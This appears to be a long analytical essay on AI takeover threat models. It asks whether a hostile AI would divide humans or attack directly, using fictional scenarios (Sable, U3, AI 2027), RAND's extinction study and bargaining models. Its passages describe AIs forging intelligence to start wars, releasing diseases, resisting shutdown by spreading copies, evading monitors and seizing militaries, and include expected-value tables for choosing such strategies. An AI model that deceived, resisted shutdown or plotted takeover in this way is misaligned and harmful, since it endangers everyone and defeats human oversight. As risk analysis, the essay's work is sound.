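Sable manipulates people constantly. It befriends lonely users, influences lobbyists, alters what social media shows and supplies tools to criminals. It also sabotages other AI companies, partly by creating conflict between them and their researchers. Here it divides people on a small scale, targeting the few who might build a rival AI. It doesn't try to turn countries or political parties against each other.

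Sable then causes a pandemic. Nobody in the story realises that Sable is responsible, and people unite to fight the disease. They run a version of Sable on every available AI chip, because it can design a treatment for each patient, and researchers make it run more efficiently. As workers die, resistance to automation disappears and factories start building robots to replace them. Sable gains more from a united humanity than it could have from a divided one, because people facing a common enemy give it things they would otherwise have argued over for years.

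Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending, human defeat, as a prediction. They compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. The story's details are therefore poor evidence that a real AI would avoid dividing people, but they show that two writers whose job is to think about takeover could describe one from beginning to end without needing a war.

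### What division would cost a strong AI

Political hatreds take years to build, so an AI that expects to win next month has little reason to spend a decade on a civil war. If Yampolskiy is right about patience, though, waiting does not in itself hurt the AI's chances. Waiting becomes risky when something may go wrong in the meantime, such as the AI's makers retraining it or someone building a rival. Rival AIs were Sable's main worry within about five months after it began gathering resources.

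The results are also hard to control. An AI that provokes a crisis between two states can't be sure that they will fight, that they will stop when it wants them to, or that neither will seize the data centres it runs in. A strong AI might prefer a pandemic. In SuperSummary's account, Sable settles on a disease because it can then choose whom to save, and it saves the workers it still needs. A war would not give it that choice. An AI with the power of social manipulation that Bostrom describes might control a war better than any human leader could, but it would still depend on millions of people reacting as it expected.

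The most serious drawback of turning people against one another may be that the AI would lose the element of surprise. Governments that expect an attack from human enemies guard their power stations, check their networks and put their armed forces on alert, and many of these precautions would also hinder an AI.

Conflict between people could also spoil an attack that depends on catching them off guard, since almost any alarm would make them more alert, but it might help an attack that depends only on nobody suspecting an AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, finds it implausible that intelligence agencies would keep blaming Sable's advanced cyberattacks on human hackers, or that nobody would suspect an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Blaming human hackers would be a more believable mistake if two governments were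 already attacking each other's networks. So the form of division that suits a strong AI best is MIRI's brief diversion, because it leaves people little time to take precautions.

### Why a direct attack might fail

All of this assumes that a very intelligent AI would also be very powerful. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that assumption. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a person is to a mouse.

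Kraus objects, more practically, that people could strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past. Laboratories could guard their materials better, AI companies could protect their models from theft, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. By the time a superintelligence appeared, billions of other capable AI agents might exist, and some might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side.

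The most detailed study of direct routes is one that Michael Vermeer led at RAND in 2025. He wrote in Scientific American that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by taking three dangers that people often regard as threats to the species (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and working out how an AI might use each one to kill everyone, leaving no survivors.

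| Route | What the team found | What stands in the AI's way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads, and people too widely spread |
| Disease | The team could not rule extinction out | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Gases that heat the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Manufacturing on a huge scale without anyone noticing |

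This is largely because the standard is total extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed all but one person in a million would leave about 8,000, which may be enough.

One of the nuclear scenarios involved turning states against each other. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes the study's three scenarios for how AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in the decision to launch, an AI might gain unauthorised control of the systems, or an AI might deceive the people in charge. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders that an adversary has left them no choice, or "hard", such as false technical data. The study did not rule out these scenarios,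 but it found that even a successful one would fall short of extinction, so the route that relies on setting states against each other was also the least able to wipe out humanity.

The study also considered combinations of threats. A disease would not have to kill everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered, and a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Conflict might therefore help a direct attack succeed, even if it could not replace one.

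RAND's study has two limits as evidence about a hostile AI. First, it examined three known dangers, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to prefer methods that nobody has foreseen, because people can't prepare for them. Examining known methods can't refute that argument, though the argument is also hard to test with evidence. Second, and more important for an AI that seeks power, RAND's team counted anything short of human extinction as a failure, but such an AI could win by making governments surrender. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 after five days of fighting and the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million.

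### What the abilities of late 2026 change

The models of late 2026 are much better at computing and science than any that Vermeer's team could have known. How much this matters depends on which of the team's four requirements for extinction these improvements help an AI meet.

The clearest change is in hacking. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test and into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. An AI that can do this is closer to controlling physical systems, because power stations and factories also run on computers. RAND's scenario of unauthorised control is therefore harder to call far-fetched than it was in 2025. But RAND's conclusion about nuclear extinction hardly changes, because better hacking makes a nuclear war more likely but not deadlier. RAND had already considered an AI that could launch every warhead in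 the world, and found that people would probably survive.

Scientific ability matters more for disease. Klare cites headlines from August and early September 2026 reporting that an AI had created viruses not found in nature and that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons. If AI can do more of the design work, one of the obstacles RAND identified is lower. But the last obstacle was reaching people who had shut themselves away, and an AI can't overcome that by knowing more biology. It would need people or machines to find them.

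Skill at mathematics matters less, because a proof doesn't give an AI control over electricity or chip factories. Sable still needed people for years after it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The remaining requirement is that the AI be able to keep going without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines a "self-sufficient" AI as one so well integrated with mines, factories and robots that it could maintain itself and keep growing if a plague killed every human. Of these, robots could change fastest. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though somebody would have to build those robots first.

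The AI abilities of late 2026 make a damaging first strike more plausible than it was when RAND published its study, but they do much less to help an AI survive afterwards. An AI that could attack but not maintain itself would have a strong reason to wait, and in the meantime it would want people to keep building robots and data centres. A prosperous and trusting world might build more of both than a divided one.

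### When the preference changes

Under the rule for comparing plans, the weak and the strong AI could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that success is worth 100 to an AI and discovery is worth −100. The chances below are invented for illustration.

| AI and plan | Chance of success | Chance of discovery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, acting directly | 0.30 | 0.70 | −40 |
| Weak AI, dividing people first | 0.50 | 0.40 | +10 |
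| Strong AI, acting directly | 0.95 | 0.05 | +90 |
| Strong AI, dividing people first | 0.90 | 0.08 | +82 |

The weak AI would divide people first, and the strong AI would attack at once. Changing the stakes would not alter either ranking, because each AI's preferred plan is more likely to succeed and less likely to be discovered. But if the penalty for discovery were more than 125, dividing people would score below zero, and the weak AI would do better to wait.

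Small changes in the chances matter more. The weak AI's score of +10 drops to zero if its chance of success falls from 50% to 45% and its chance of discovery rises from 40% to 45%. It would still prefer division to a direct attack, but no longer to waiting. The strong AI's choice is also sensitive to small changes. If its direct attack had a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of discovery, the attack would score +80, less than the +82 for dividing people first.

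That last comparison is a little unfair, because whatever made the direct attack harder would probably also hurt a plan that ends with the same attack. It is better to treat division as a first stage. Let *a* be the chance that people discover the AI while it is dividing them, *s*₁ its chance of winning if it attacks now, and *s*₂ its chance of winning if it attacks after a successful division. If every failed attack leads to discovery, dividing first is the better plan when

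**(1 − a) × s₂ > s₁**

Suppose that division always halves the AI's chance of failure. The table shows the greatest risk of discovery that it could accept in exchange.

| Chance of winning now | Chance after dividing people | Greatest acceptable risk while dividing them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

This is a firmer basis for the view that a strong AI would act directly, because it doesn't depend on any single guess. The closer an AI is to certain victory, the less division can add and the less risk is worth taking for it. The earlier campaign of 200 small acts, with its 18% risk of exposure, would be acceptable to the first two AIs in the table and far too risky for the others. Delay is also a risk. If division takes a year, and each month brings a 2% chance that the AI's makers replace it, the AI has a 22% chance of losing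 everything from the delay alone.

The calculation uses the AI's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, whose writer has a background in social science and national security, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the period in which an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. Armies with great advantages sometimes lose through bad luck, and people often attack too early because they overrate themselves. An AI of roughly human intelligence might also attack too early, especially if it expected its makers to retrain it. The reviewer's example is an AI with exceptional hacking skills that fakes a warning of attack in the hope of setting off a nuclear war. That plan is quick and relies on hacking, like a direct attack, but it works by making states fight each other.

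An AI that believed its chance of winning was 95% when it was really 60% would attack directly. It would calculate the attack's value as +90, but the true value would be +20, and people would defeat it 40% of the time.

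## The case that human conflict would endanger the AI itself

An AI that attacks humanity directly may lose because it overrates itself. Getting people to fight each other could defeat it even without that mistake, because its computers would be in the middle of the war. Fighting destroys power stations and chip factories and kills the people who run them. Governments at war take emergency powers and attack each other's data centres. Wars also spread or stop in ways nobody planned, and people who uncovered the plot might make peace so they could turn on the AI.

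Two detailed scenarios from 2025 differ on whether a hostile AI would start a war between countries before attacking humanity. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, an AI called U3 starts a war between the United States and China before it attacks. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues), a forecast in the form of a story, hostile AIs arrange a peace between the same two countries and attack afterwards.

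The dangers of war matter less to an AI that doesn't care about surviving. Few AIs would be indifferent to survival, according to Omohundro's argument. But an AI might want a war so much that it would accept shutdown once the war had started, or it might expect its makers to delete it next week whatever it did. The rule for comparing plans would then count discovery as almost no loss. The AI that values harm scored +1 for provoking civil violence when discovery counted as a loss of 50. It would score +6 if discovery counted as no loss.

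### War destroys what the AI runs on

An AI needs electricity, working chips and, for now, people to maintain both. Chips may be the hardest to replace. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and hawks in the Chinese government urge action against Taiwan. In Clymer's story, U3 exploits the same dispute. An AI that started a war over Taiwan would put its own supply of new chips at risk.

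An AI could partly protect itself by running in several places. U3 runs in data centres in the United States, Israel, China and Russia, and on hidden groups of computers equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The war it starts destroys data centres in China, presumably including some it uses. If an AI ran in four countries, and a war had an independent one-in-two chance of destroying its computers in each, it would lose all of them only one time in sixteen. But an AI can't copy a chip factory the way it copies itself, so it might survive the war with no way to replace its chips as they wore out.

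An AI needs people until robots can do their work. After U3 has killed most of humanity, it still relies on human recruits to run its production lines, and robots don't outnumber them until 2031. In *AI 2027*, the AIs produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but only because the human economy is thriving and investors have put trillions of dollars into new factories. A war in 2027 would have made those AIs depend on people for longer.

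An AI that just wanted a war to start would need electricity only until it did. The argument has much more force against an AI that wants extinction, even one that doesn't mind dying along with everyone else. RAND's team thought people would probably survive a full nuclear war, so the AI would have to keep working amid the destruction to kill the survivors.

### Governments at war watch computers more closely

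In *AI 2027*, the American government becomes intrusive merely because it fears that China will win the AI race. It wiretaps employees of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, and restricts the company's internet connections. It prepares to seize other companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. It also asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on data centres in China. A smaller group of officials worries that an AI might escape and ally with a foreign enemy, so the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system. A war would give officials a reason to take many such steps at once.

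Location offers an AI some protection. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that data centres may stand inside cities, so people might be unable to attack an AI without killing huge numbers of civilians. The risk to civilians would probably deter a government from bombing its own data centres, but it might not deter an enemy that was already bombing the city.

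But an emergency can also loosen control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they overcome their discomfort at letting machines act without human approval. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Scrutiny is therefore a serious danger to an AI hiding on somebody else's computers, but less so to one that the army thinks it needs. Such an AI may gain more from the fear of war than from war itself, because fear leads governments to build weapons for the AI and a war would use them up.

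If an AI doesn't care about surviving, scrutiny matters to it mainly in the months before the war, when a careful search could expose the plot and prevent the war. Once the war begins, discovery would matter to the AI only if it came soon enough to stop the fighting.

### Wars don't stop where anyone planned

An AI could get a smaller war than it wanted. In Clymer's story, the AI U3 hopes that its war will become a full nuclear exchange between the United States and China. But national security officials grow suspicious about how the war began, and a nuclear exchange looks less and less likely. Clymer could have let U3 succeed, but he writes that "even AI superintelligence cannot dictate the course of history".

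An AI that tried to start a limited war between humans could get a larger one. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that wars stay limited because both sides recognise the same obvious stopping places, or *focal points*, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same. An AI that wanted two armies to exhaust each other without destroying its data centres would need both governments to respect such limits. But it would have spent months convincing each government that the other couldn't be trusted, which makes the limits less likely to hold.

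Suppose a provoked war has a 40% chance of fizzling out, a 40% chance of weakening both armies as the AI intends, and a 20% chance of growing until it destroys the AI's computers. For an AI that seeks power, the plan works only 40% of the time. For an AI that only wants people to die and doesn't care whether it survives, the plan works 60% of the time, failing only if the war fizzles out.

### A discovered plot would give people a common enemy

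In Clymer's story, U3 releases engineered diseases two weeks after the war starts. The United States and China quickly sign an emergency treaty because they now have a common enemy in the pandemic and in whoever or whatever caused it. When U3 later reveals itself, their forces fight it together.

This reconciliation does them little good, because they have already fired most of their conventional long-range missiles at each other and have few left to use against U3's bases. The common enemy also doesn't unite every country. U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders, and Russia accepts, so the United States and China launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities.

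People would have to find out early that the AI was working against them, and enough of them would have to believe it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers collect several kinds of evidence that their AI is working against them, but all of it is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. Unlike the movement in Park and Tegmark's model, the committee isn't sure that the AI is its opponent.

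Of the four dangers, this one matters most to an AI that doesn't care about surviving. Such an AI may accept being destroyed, but it would still want people to keep fighting. If people discovered the plot in the first week, they could end the war almost immediately, and governments that had nearly destroyed each other because of a forged message would probably check the next one more carefully.

### Why U3 wants a war

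In Clymer's story, U3 expects that it could win by releasing its diseases without a war, but it waits for one to improve its odds. The diseases would kill soldiers but wouldn't reach submarine crews, or pilots who got to shelters in time. U3 plans to build an industrial economy from hidden bases after the attack, and these surviving forces could destroy the bases before they were strong enough to defend themselves.

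The AI therefore feeds false intelligence to both sides. American spies become confident that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and Chinese leaders hear that the United States is planning a surprise attack on their AI supply chains. Each side's precautions seem to confirm the other's fears. Then a forged order leads an American ship to strike a Chinese base. The strike surprises the American president, but he decides that war was probably coming and asks Congress to authorise it. Within two weeks, both countries have worn down their navies and airbases.

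U3 is also in a hurry because other AIs are growing stronger and more numerous, and some of them are loyal to people. One has already accused U3 of being misaligned, though officials dismissed the warning as a competitor's complaint. U3 can't risk waiting for presidents and generals to put it in charge of their armies, so the path it chooses "is more violent than it would have liked".

### Why the AIs in *AI 2027* want peace

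In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's most advanced AI, Agent-5, considers an open coup at the end of 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it gives excellent advice, and politicians come to depend on it. American politics becomes friendlier and less partisan. During 2028, Agent-5 uses the fear of Chinese weapons to get itself into the armed forces and the factories that supply them.

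By 2029 both countries have enormous arsenals, and Agent-5 has a Chinese counterpart with different goals. The two AIs propose that a new system, Consensus-1, replace them both and serve both nations. Governments celebrate this as a diplomatic triumph, but Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. The AIs arrange this because they "didn't want to have to fight each other". Consensus-1 waits while robots fill one region after another, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

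This plan is less peaceful than it first appears, because the AIs use a division strategy. They worsen the hostility between two states for a year to get robots and weapons, and end it once they have what they need and a war would start to harm them.

| | Clymer's story | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | Several, some of them loyal to people | One serious rival, which is willing to make a deal |
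| Control of the armed forces | Mostly human | Increasingly in the hands of the AIs |
| The AIs on each side | Copies of U3 on both | Different AIs with different goals |
| Workers after the attack | Human recruits | Robots |

The most important difference is who controls the weapons. Each missile the United States and China fire at each other is one they can't fire at U3. In *AI 2027*, the same war would use up weapons the AIs expect to command. It would also leave at least one of the two AIs on the losing side, whereas U3 has copies in both countries and doesn't care which one wins.

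Time matters nearly as much. Agent-5 passes up its coup about 30 months before the final attack. Suppose a patient plan like this succeeds 95% of the time if nothing interrupts it, and starting a war now succeeds half the time. If each month brings a 1% chance that a rival or a suspicious official ends the plan, the patient plan succeeds about 70% of the time and is clearly better. If the monthly risk is 5%, it succeeds only about 20% of the time and the war is better. The two are equally good at a risk of about 2.1%. U3 and Agent-5 could therefore have identical goals and reason equally well, but still make opposite choices because one has more dangerous rivals.

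Neither story shows that its plan would work. Clymer calls his "not a prediction" and warns that his guesses about the ending are probably wildly off. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it compares guessing such an AI's strategy to guessing the chess moves of a far better player. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, later said in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a discussion of criticisms by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, that real events would probably be much less clean. He could imagine "a messy war" instead of the AI's quick victory, and said there had been pressure to keep the scenario simple and short. He still thought humanity would probably lose. But if the final attack could turn into a long fight, even Consensus-1 would have some reason to want human armies weakened beforehand.

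### A failed escalation

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in early 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, describes a third scenario, in which several AI companies are in a close race and the hostile AI resists being shut down. The American government orders OpenBrain to shut down a system called Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy has allied itself with China's leading AI, Deep-2. Agent-4 then spreads more copies around the world and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen governments start using it, including those of Russia, India and Brazil.

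Agent-4 deliberately makes the world less stable. It helps criminal groups because a government facing a crime wave is more willing to let an AI help its police. Together with Deep-2, it spreads hostility towards the United States, and several frightened governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and missiles. The two AIs estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They can't wait for better odds because the United States has far more computing power and its AI, Elara-3, will soon overtake them.

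In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps improving its AI. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threat, but Elara-3, which is loyal to them, advises against it. Elara-3 points out that the hostile AIs are behind many of these moves and don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone industry and then stops.

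Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't push the conflict far enough, so they contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. They would probably lose a war, but they know that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths it would cause, so they can ask for more than their strength would justify. Elara-3 accepts. In this scenario, the hostile AIs benefit from the threat of war even though they never get the war they wanted.

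According to the AI Futures Project, the two AIs are willing to risk destruction partly because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, so caution wouldn't save them for long. They also value control of whole galaxies enough to take that risk, which most people wouldn't. An AI can therefore act as though it doesn't care about surviving when it has no safe option left.

Other parts of the scenario support the view that conflict endangers an AI. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to the company that makes Elara-3. The treaty that ends the crisis begins by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 accept this because they expect their share of space later, but an AI without such a deal would simply have lost most of the machines it could run on.

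These three scenarios aren't independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, for conversations that inspired his story, and Kokotajlo helped choose the events of the 2026 scenario. Any assumption the three share may just reflect the views of a small group of friends and colleagues. Kokotajlo thought the 2026 ending was a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said that sudden treaties happen quite often in the exercises his group runs. He added that the crisis might have led to a third world war instead.

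### Why a deal usually beats a war

In April 2024, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, gave a more general reason to doubt that an AI would choose war. He was commenting on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Many social scientists, perhaps most, think war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational, well-informed parties that can negotiate. Barnett argued that the same should hold for AIs and people.

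*The puzzle of war* gives a simple example. Two sides want a prize worth 10 million gold pieces. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a war and the weaker has a 40% chance, and each would spend 2 million on the fighting. The stronger side can therefore expect 4 million from a war and the weaker can expect 2 million. Avoiding war would leave another 4 million for them to share, so both would prefer many possible deals to fighting.

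The two sides in the example don't have to like each other or want the same things. Barnett thought people often miss this when they assume a misaligned AI would attack. Strangers have different goals, and so do countries, but they mostly trade and compromise because fighting wastes resources. One could easily name a group of people who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could seize the rest if they acted together. Barnett said they don't try largely because they aren't coordinated, and AIs might not be either.

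The argument depends on the AI continuing to lose a lot from war. *AGI & War* objects that killing people is wasteful today because most of the value of production comes from human work. If machines did nearly all the work, an AI would lose much less by killing people. This is the dependence argument again, which weakens as robots improve.

### Why a deal might fail

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied to Barnett that economists are still confused about what causes wars. When Goldstein introduced *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on a forum, he wrote that an exchange between Dai and Barnett had partly inspired the paper. He accepts that a deal is usually better than a war for both sides, but argues that AIs and people would be unusually bad at reaching one. He considers only AIs of roughly human power, because a much weaker AI would pose little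 danger and a much stronger one would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

In the model he uses, two sides, A and B, want a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a share *d* of the prize. A should accept any deal that gives it at least *p*(1 − *d*), and B should accept any deal that gives it at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both should therefore prefer peace if

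**p(1 − d) ≤ A's share ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)**

The gap between those two limits is *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% is acceptable to both.

*Information failures* can close the gap. Suppose A thinks that it would win with probability *a*, while B thinks that A's chance is only *b*. No deal can satisfy both if

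**a − b > d / (1 − d)**

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the two sides would have to disagree about their chances of winning by more than 25 percentage points to rule out a deal. In Dai's example, an AI puts its chance of winning at 99% while people put their own at 50%. With that 49-point disagreement, a deal is possible only if the war would destroy at least a third of the prize. Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has ever fought such a war, and many people find it hard to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Either side might also bluff.

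*Commitment problems* can prevent a deal even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war now and a 70% chance next year, and a war at either time would destroy a fifth of the prize. People can expect 56% of the prize if they fight now. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 56% next year, which leaves them with 44% or less. The AI could promise not to use its new strength, but people would have no way to enforce the promise, so they do better by attacking now. Goldstein adds that some concessions make this worse. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let an AI improve itself.

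### An AI that profits from other people's war

Goldstein considers a war between AI and humanity. In a division strategy, the AI is a third party that hopes to gain from a war between two states, while those states suffer most of the losses. Barnett's argument explains why the two states would rather make a deal with each other, but not why the AI would want them to.

An AI in this position has to make the states' bargaining fail. Based on Goldstein's causes of war, it could do this by making both sides overconfident or by convincing one side that the other is about to attack. A government that expects an attack compares starting the war itself with letting its enemy start it, instead of comparing war with peace.

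Suppose two equal rivals each hold half of the prize, and whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time. The table shows what the AI would have to make them believe.

| Share of the prize that war would destroy | Gap needed between the two sides' estimates of the odds | How likely one side must think an attack is before it strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 25 points | 11% |
| 50% | Impossible | 67% |
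| 90% | Impossible | 96% |

Overconfidence alone can't start a war that would destroy half the prize or more, because even two governments that were both certain of victory would do at least as well by splitting it. A false warning can start such a war, but the more the war would destroy, the surer one side has to be that the warning is true. This fits U3's experience, where forged reports start a conventional war but some doubt among officials keeps it from going nuclear. Real leaders may calculate less carefully than the ones in this model, especially when they are frightened.

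The AI might also find two states that already have good reasons to distrust each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that if a state expects a rival to build superintelligence first, it has a strong motive to attack before that happens, because the rival can't credibly promise how it would use that power. The AI could encourage such an attack by exaggerating how close the rival was to building it.

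Barnett's reasoning suggests that people could also give the AI something in return for leaving them alone. Suppose two states would lose a total of 20 in a war that would be worth only 5 to the AI. Everyone would be better off if the states gave the AI 6 to keep the peace. But an AI that depends on deniability would have to reveal itself to collect, and the states would then do better to shut it down and keep the 6. They can't credibly promise not to, so Goldstein's commitment problem prevents this deal as well.

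Agent-4 and Deep-2 solve this problem by contacting Elara-3 only after they control enough weapons that nobody can easily switch them off. In that scenario, people have a loyal AI to negotiate for them. Without one, they might be unable to tell whether the hostile AIs meant to keep their side of the deal. Thane Ruthenis, a participant in the discussion of Buterin's criticisms, thought people could never make a real bargain with a superintelligence on their own, because it would sabotage any tool it gave them for checking its promises.

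## The case that conflict is likelier as a by-product than as a plan

AI could set people against one another even if no system is hostile or chooses to do so. People might use it against each other in their own disputes. A company's system might stir up anger because anger keeps customers watching. Many separate harms from AI might weaken a society until it can't withstand an ordinary crisis. Because these causes differ, a precaution against one may do nothing about the others.

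### People using AI against other people

A hostile AI would not need a drive to harm humans, just as Deep Blue aimed at checkmate without having any drives. Even so, a common objection to talk of hostile AI is that computers have no wish to harm anyone. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) observes that if computers had a drive to harm humans, they could already have acted on it in many ways. The paper leaves open whether AI will one day have such a drive. Its observation tells us little about future systems, because most computers so far have been unable to make a plan of any kind.

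The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. He believes any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's survival. If he is wrong, he expects people to have other powerful AIs on their side. He worries more about people who train an AI and send it to hurt other people. Franzen accepts that an AI can have values of its own, but his view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have good ones contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

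In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its model Claude. According to a summary quoted in security researcher Bruce Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026), AI agents did more and more of the hacking, surveillance and propaganda work, while humans chose the targets, set the goals and reviewed the important results. Some propagandists invented journalists and ran fake news sites in many languages, but their large output often attracted little genuine interest.

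This record shows who was giving the orders, but it comes from a company looking for customers who break its rules. That kind of search might never find an AI that was following its own plan. The record is also better evidence of effort than of damage, since propaganda has no effect if nobody reads it.

If misuse is the main danger, the focus should be on the people and governments who would gain from a conflict and their access to capable AI. Making AI more obedient would not help much. An AI that inflames a rival country's politics on a government's orders is already doing what its user intends, so it isn't misaligned.

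### Feeds that profit from anger

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known argument that AI can divide people without intending to. It concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose what each person sees on a social media site. A recommender scored on clicks can raise its score by learning what its users like. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes Russell's point that it can also do so by making its users more predictable. Russell thought that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the system may gain by making its users more extreme.

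A news feed trained to maximise clicks gains from making readers more partisan only if its training counts clicks far enough into the future. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on half the stories in her feed, while a committed partisan clicks on 90% of the stories that favour his side. Suppose also that the feed could make the moderate a partisan by showing her ten one-sided stories, and that she would click on only three of them. Over those ten stories, the feed loses two clicks by converting her. Over 100 stories, it gets 84 clicks if it converts her and 50 if it doesn't. Converting her breaks even at 15 stories, so a system trained to maximise only the next click would leave her politics as they are.

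Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues make the same point about the long run in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They argue that before releasing a recommender, designers should estimate how it would change its users, judge whether the change is acceptable, and perhaps train the system to avoid unwanted changes. In their simulations, recommenders that kept users' preferences within set limits avoided manipulation and still held attention. The results show that the incentive exists and that designers may be able to remove it, but not that any real feed has converted anyone, since the users in these experiments were simulated too.

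A recommender system could turn people against one another without any long-term planning. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that people tend to like, share and comment on hateful posts more than on others, so a system that maximises engagement may recommend more of them. It also describes the *filter bubble*, in which a feed narrows over time to things the user already agrees with. The first kind of feed would show users many infuriating opponents and the second hardly any, but both could plausibly make people think worse of the other side.

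Russell has claimed that social media AI is already misaligned with humanity (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*). Like the video system that filled people's screens with quarrels, a feed that makes the moderate reader more extreme is misaligned but not hostile. It changes her because that produces clicks, and it gains nothing if she later gets into a fight. It would just as readily make her a fanatical football supporter if that produced as many clicks.

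Anyone worried about AI causing conflict as a by-product should look at what a company trains its systems to maximise, and over what period. Searching for an intruder wouldn't help, because the system is doing what its owner pays for.

### Damage without going rogue

*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) extends this reasoning beyond social media. It defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither expected nor wanted, such as a tax loophole or an electoral district drawn to favour one party. A person might tell an AI to find hacks. An AI might also find one by itself while doing something else, which Schneier considers worse "because we might never know it happened".

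This happens because people never state their goals completely. In one simulated football match, an AI learned to kick the ball out of play, because the opposing goalkeeper then had to leave the goal to throw it back in. A robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to stop bumping into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on its back. Schneier also recalls that Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same cheat without anyone asking for it or noticing.

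People often state political goals incompletely. A party might ask an AI to win a close local election and forget to add that the two halves of the town should still be able to live together afterwards. A good campaign manager would know that without being told, but an AI might not. In a talk described in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*, Schneier gave recommendation algorithms as an existing example, because they push extremist content when people respond to it.

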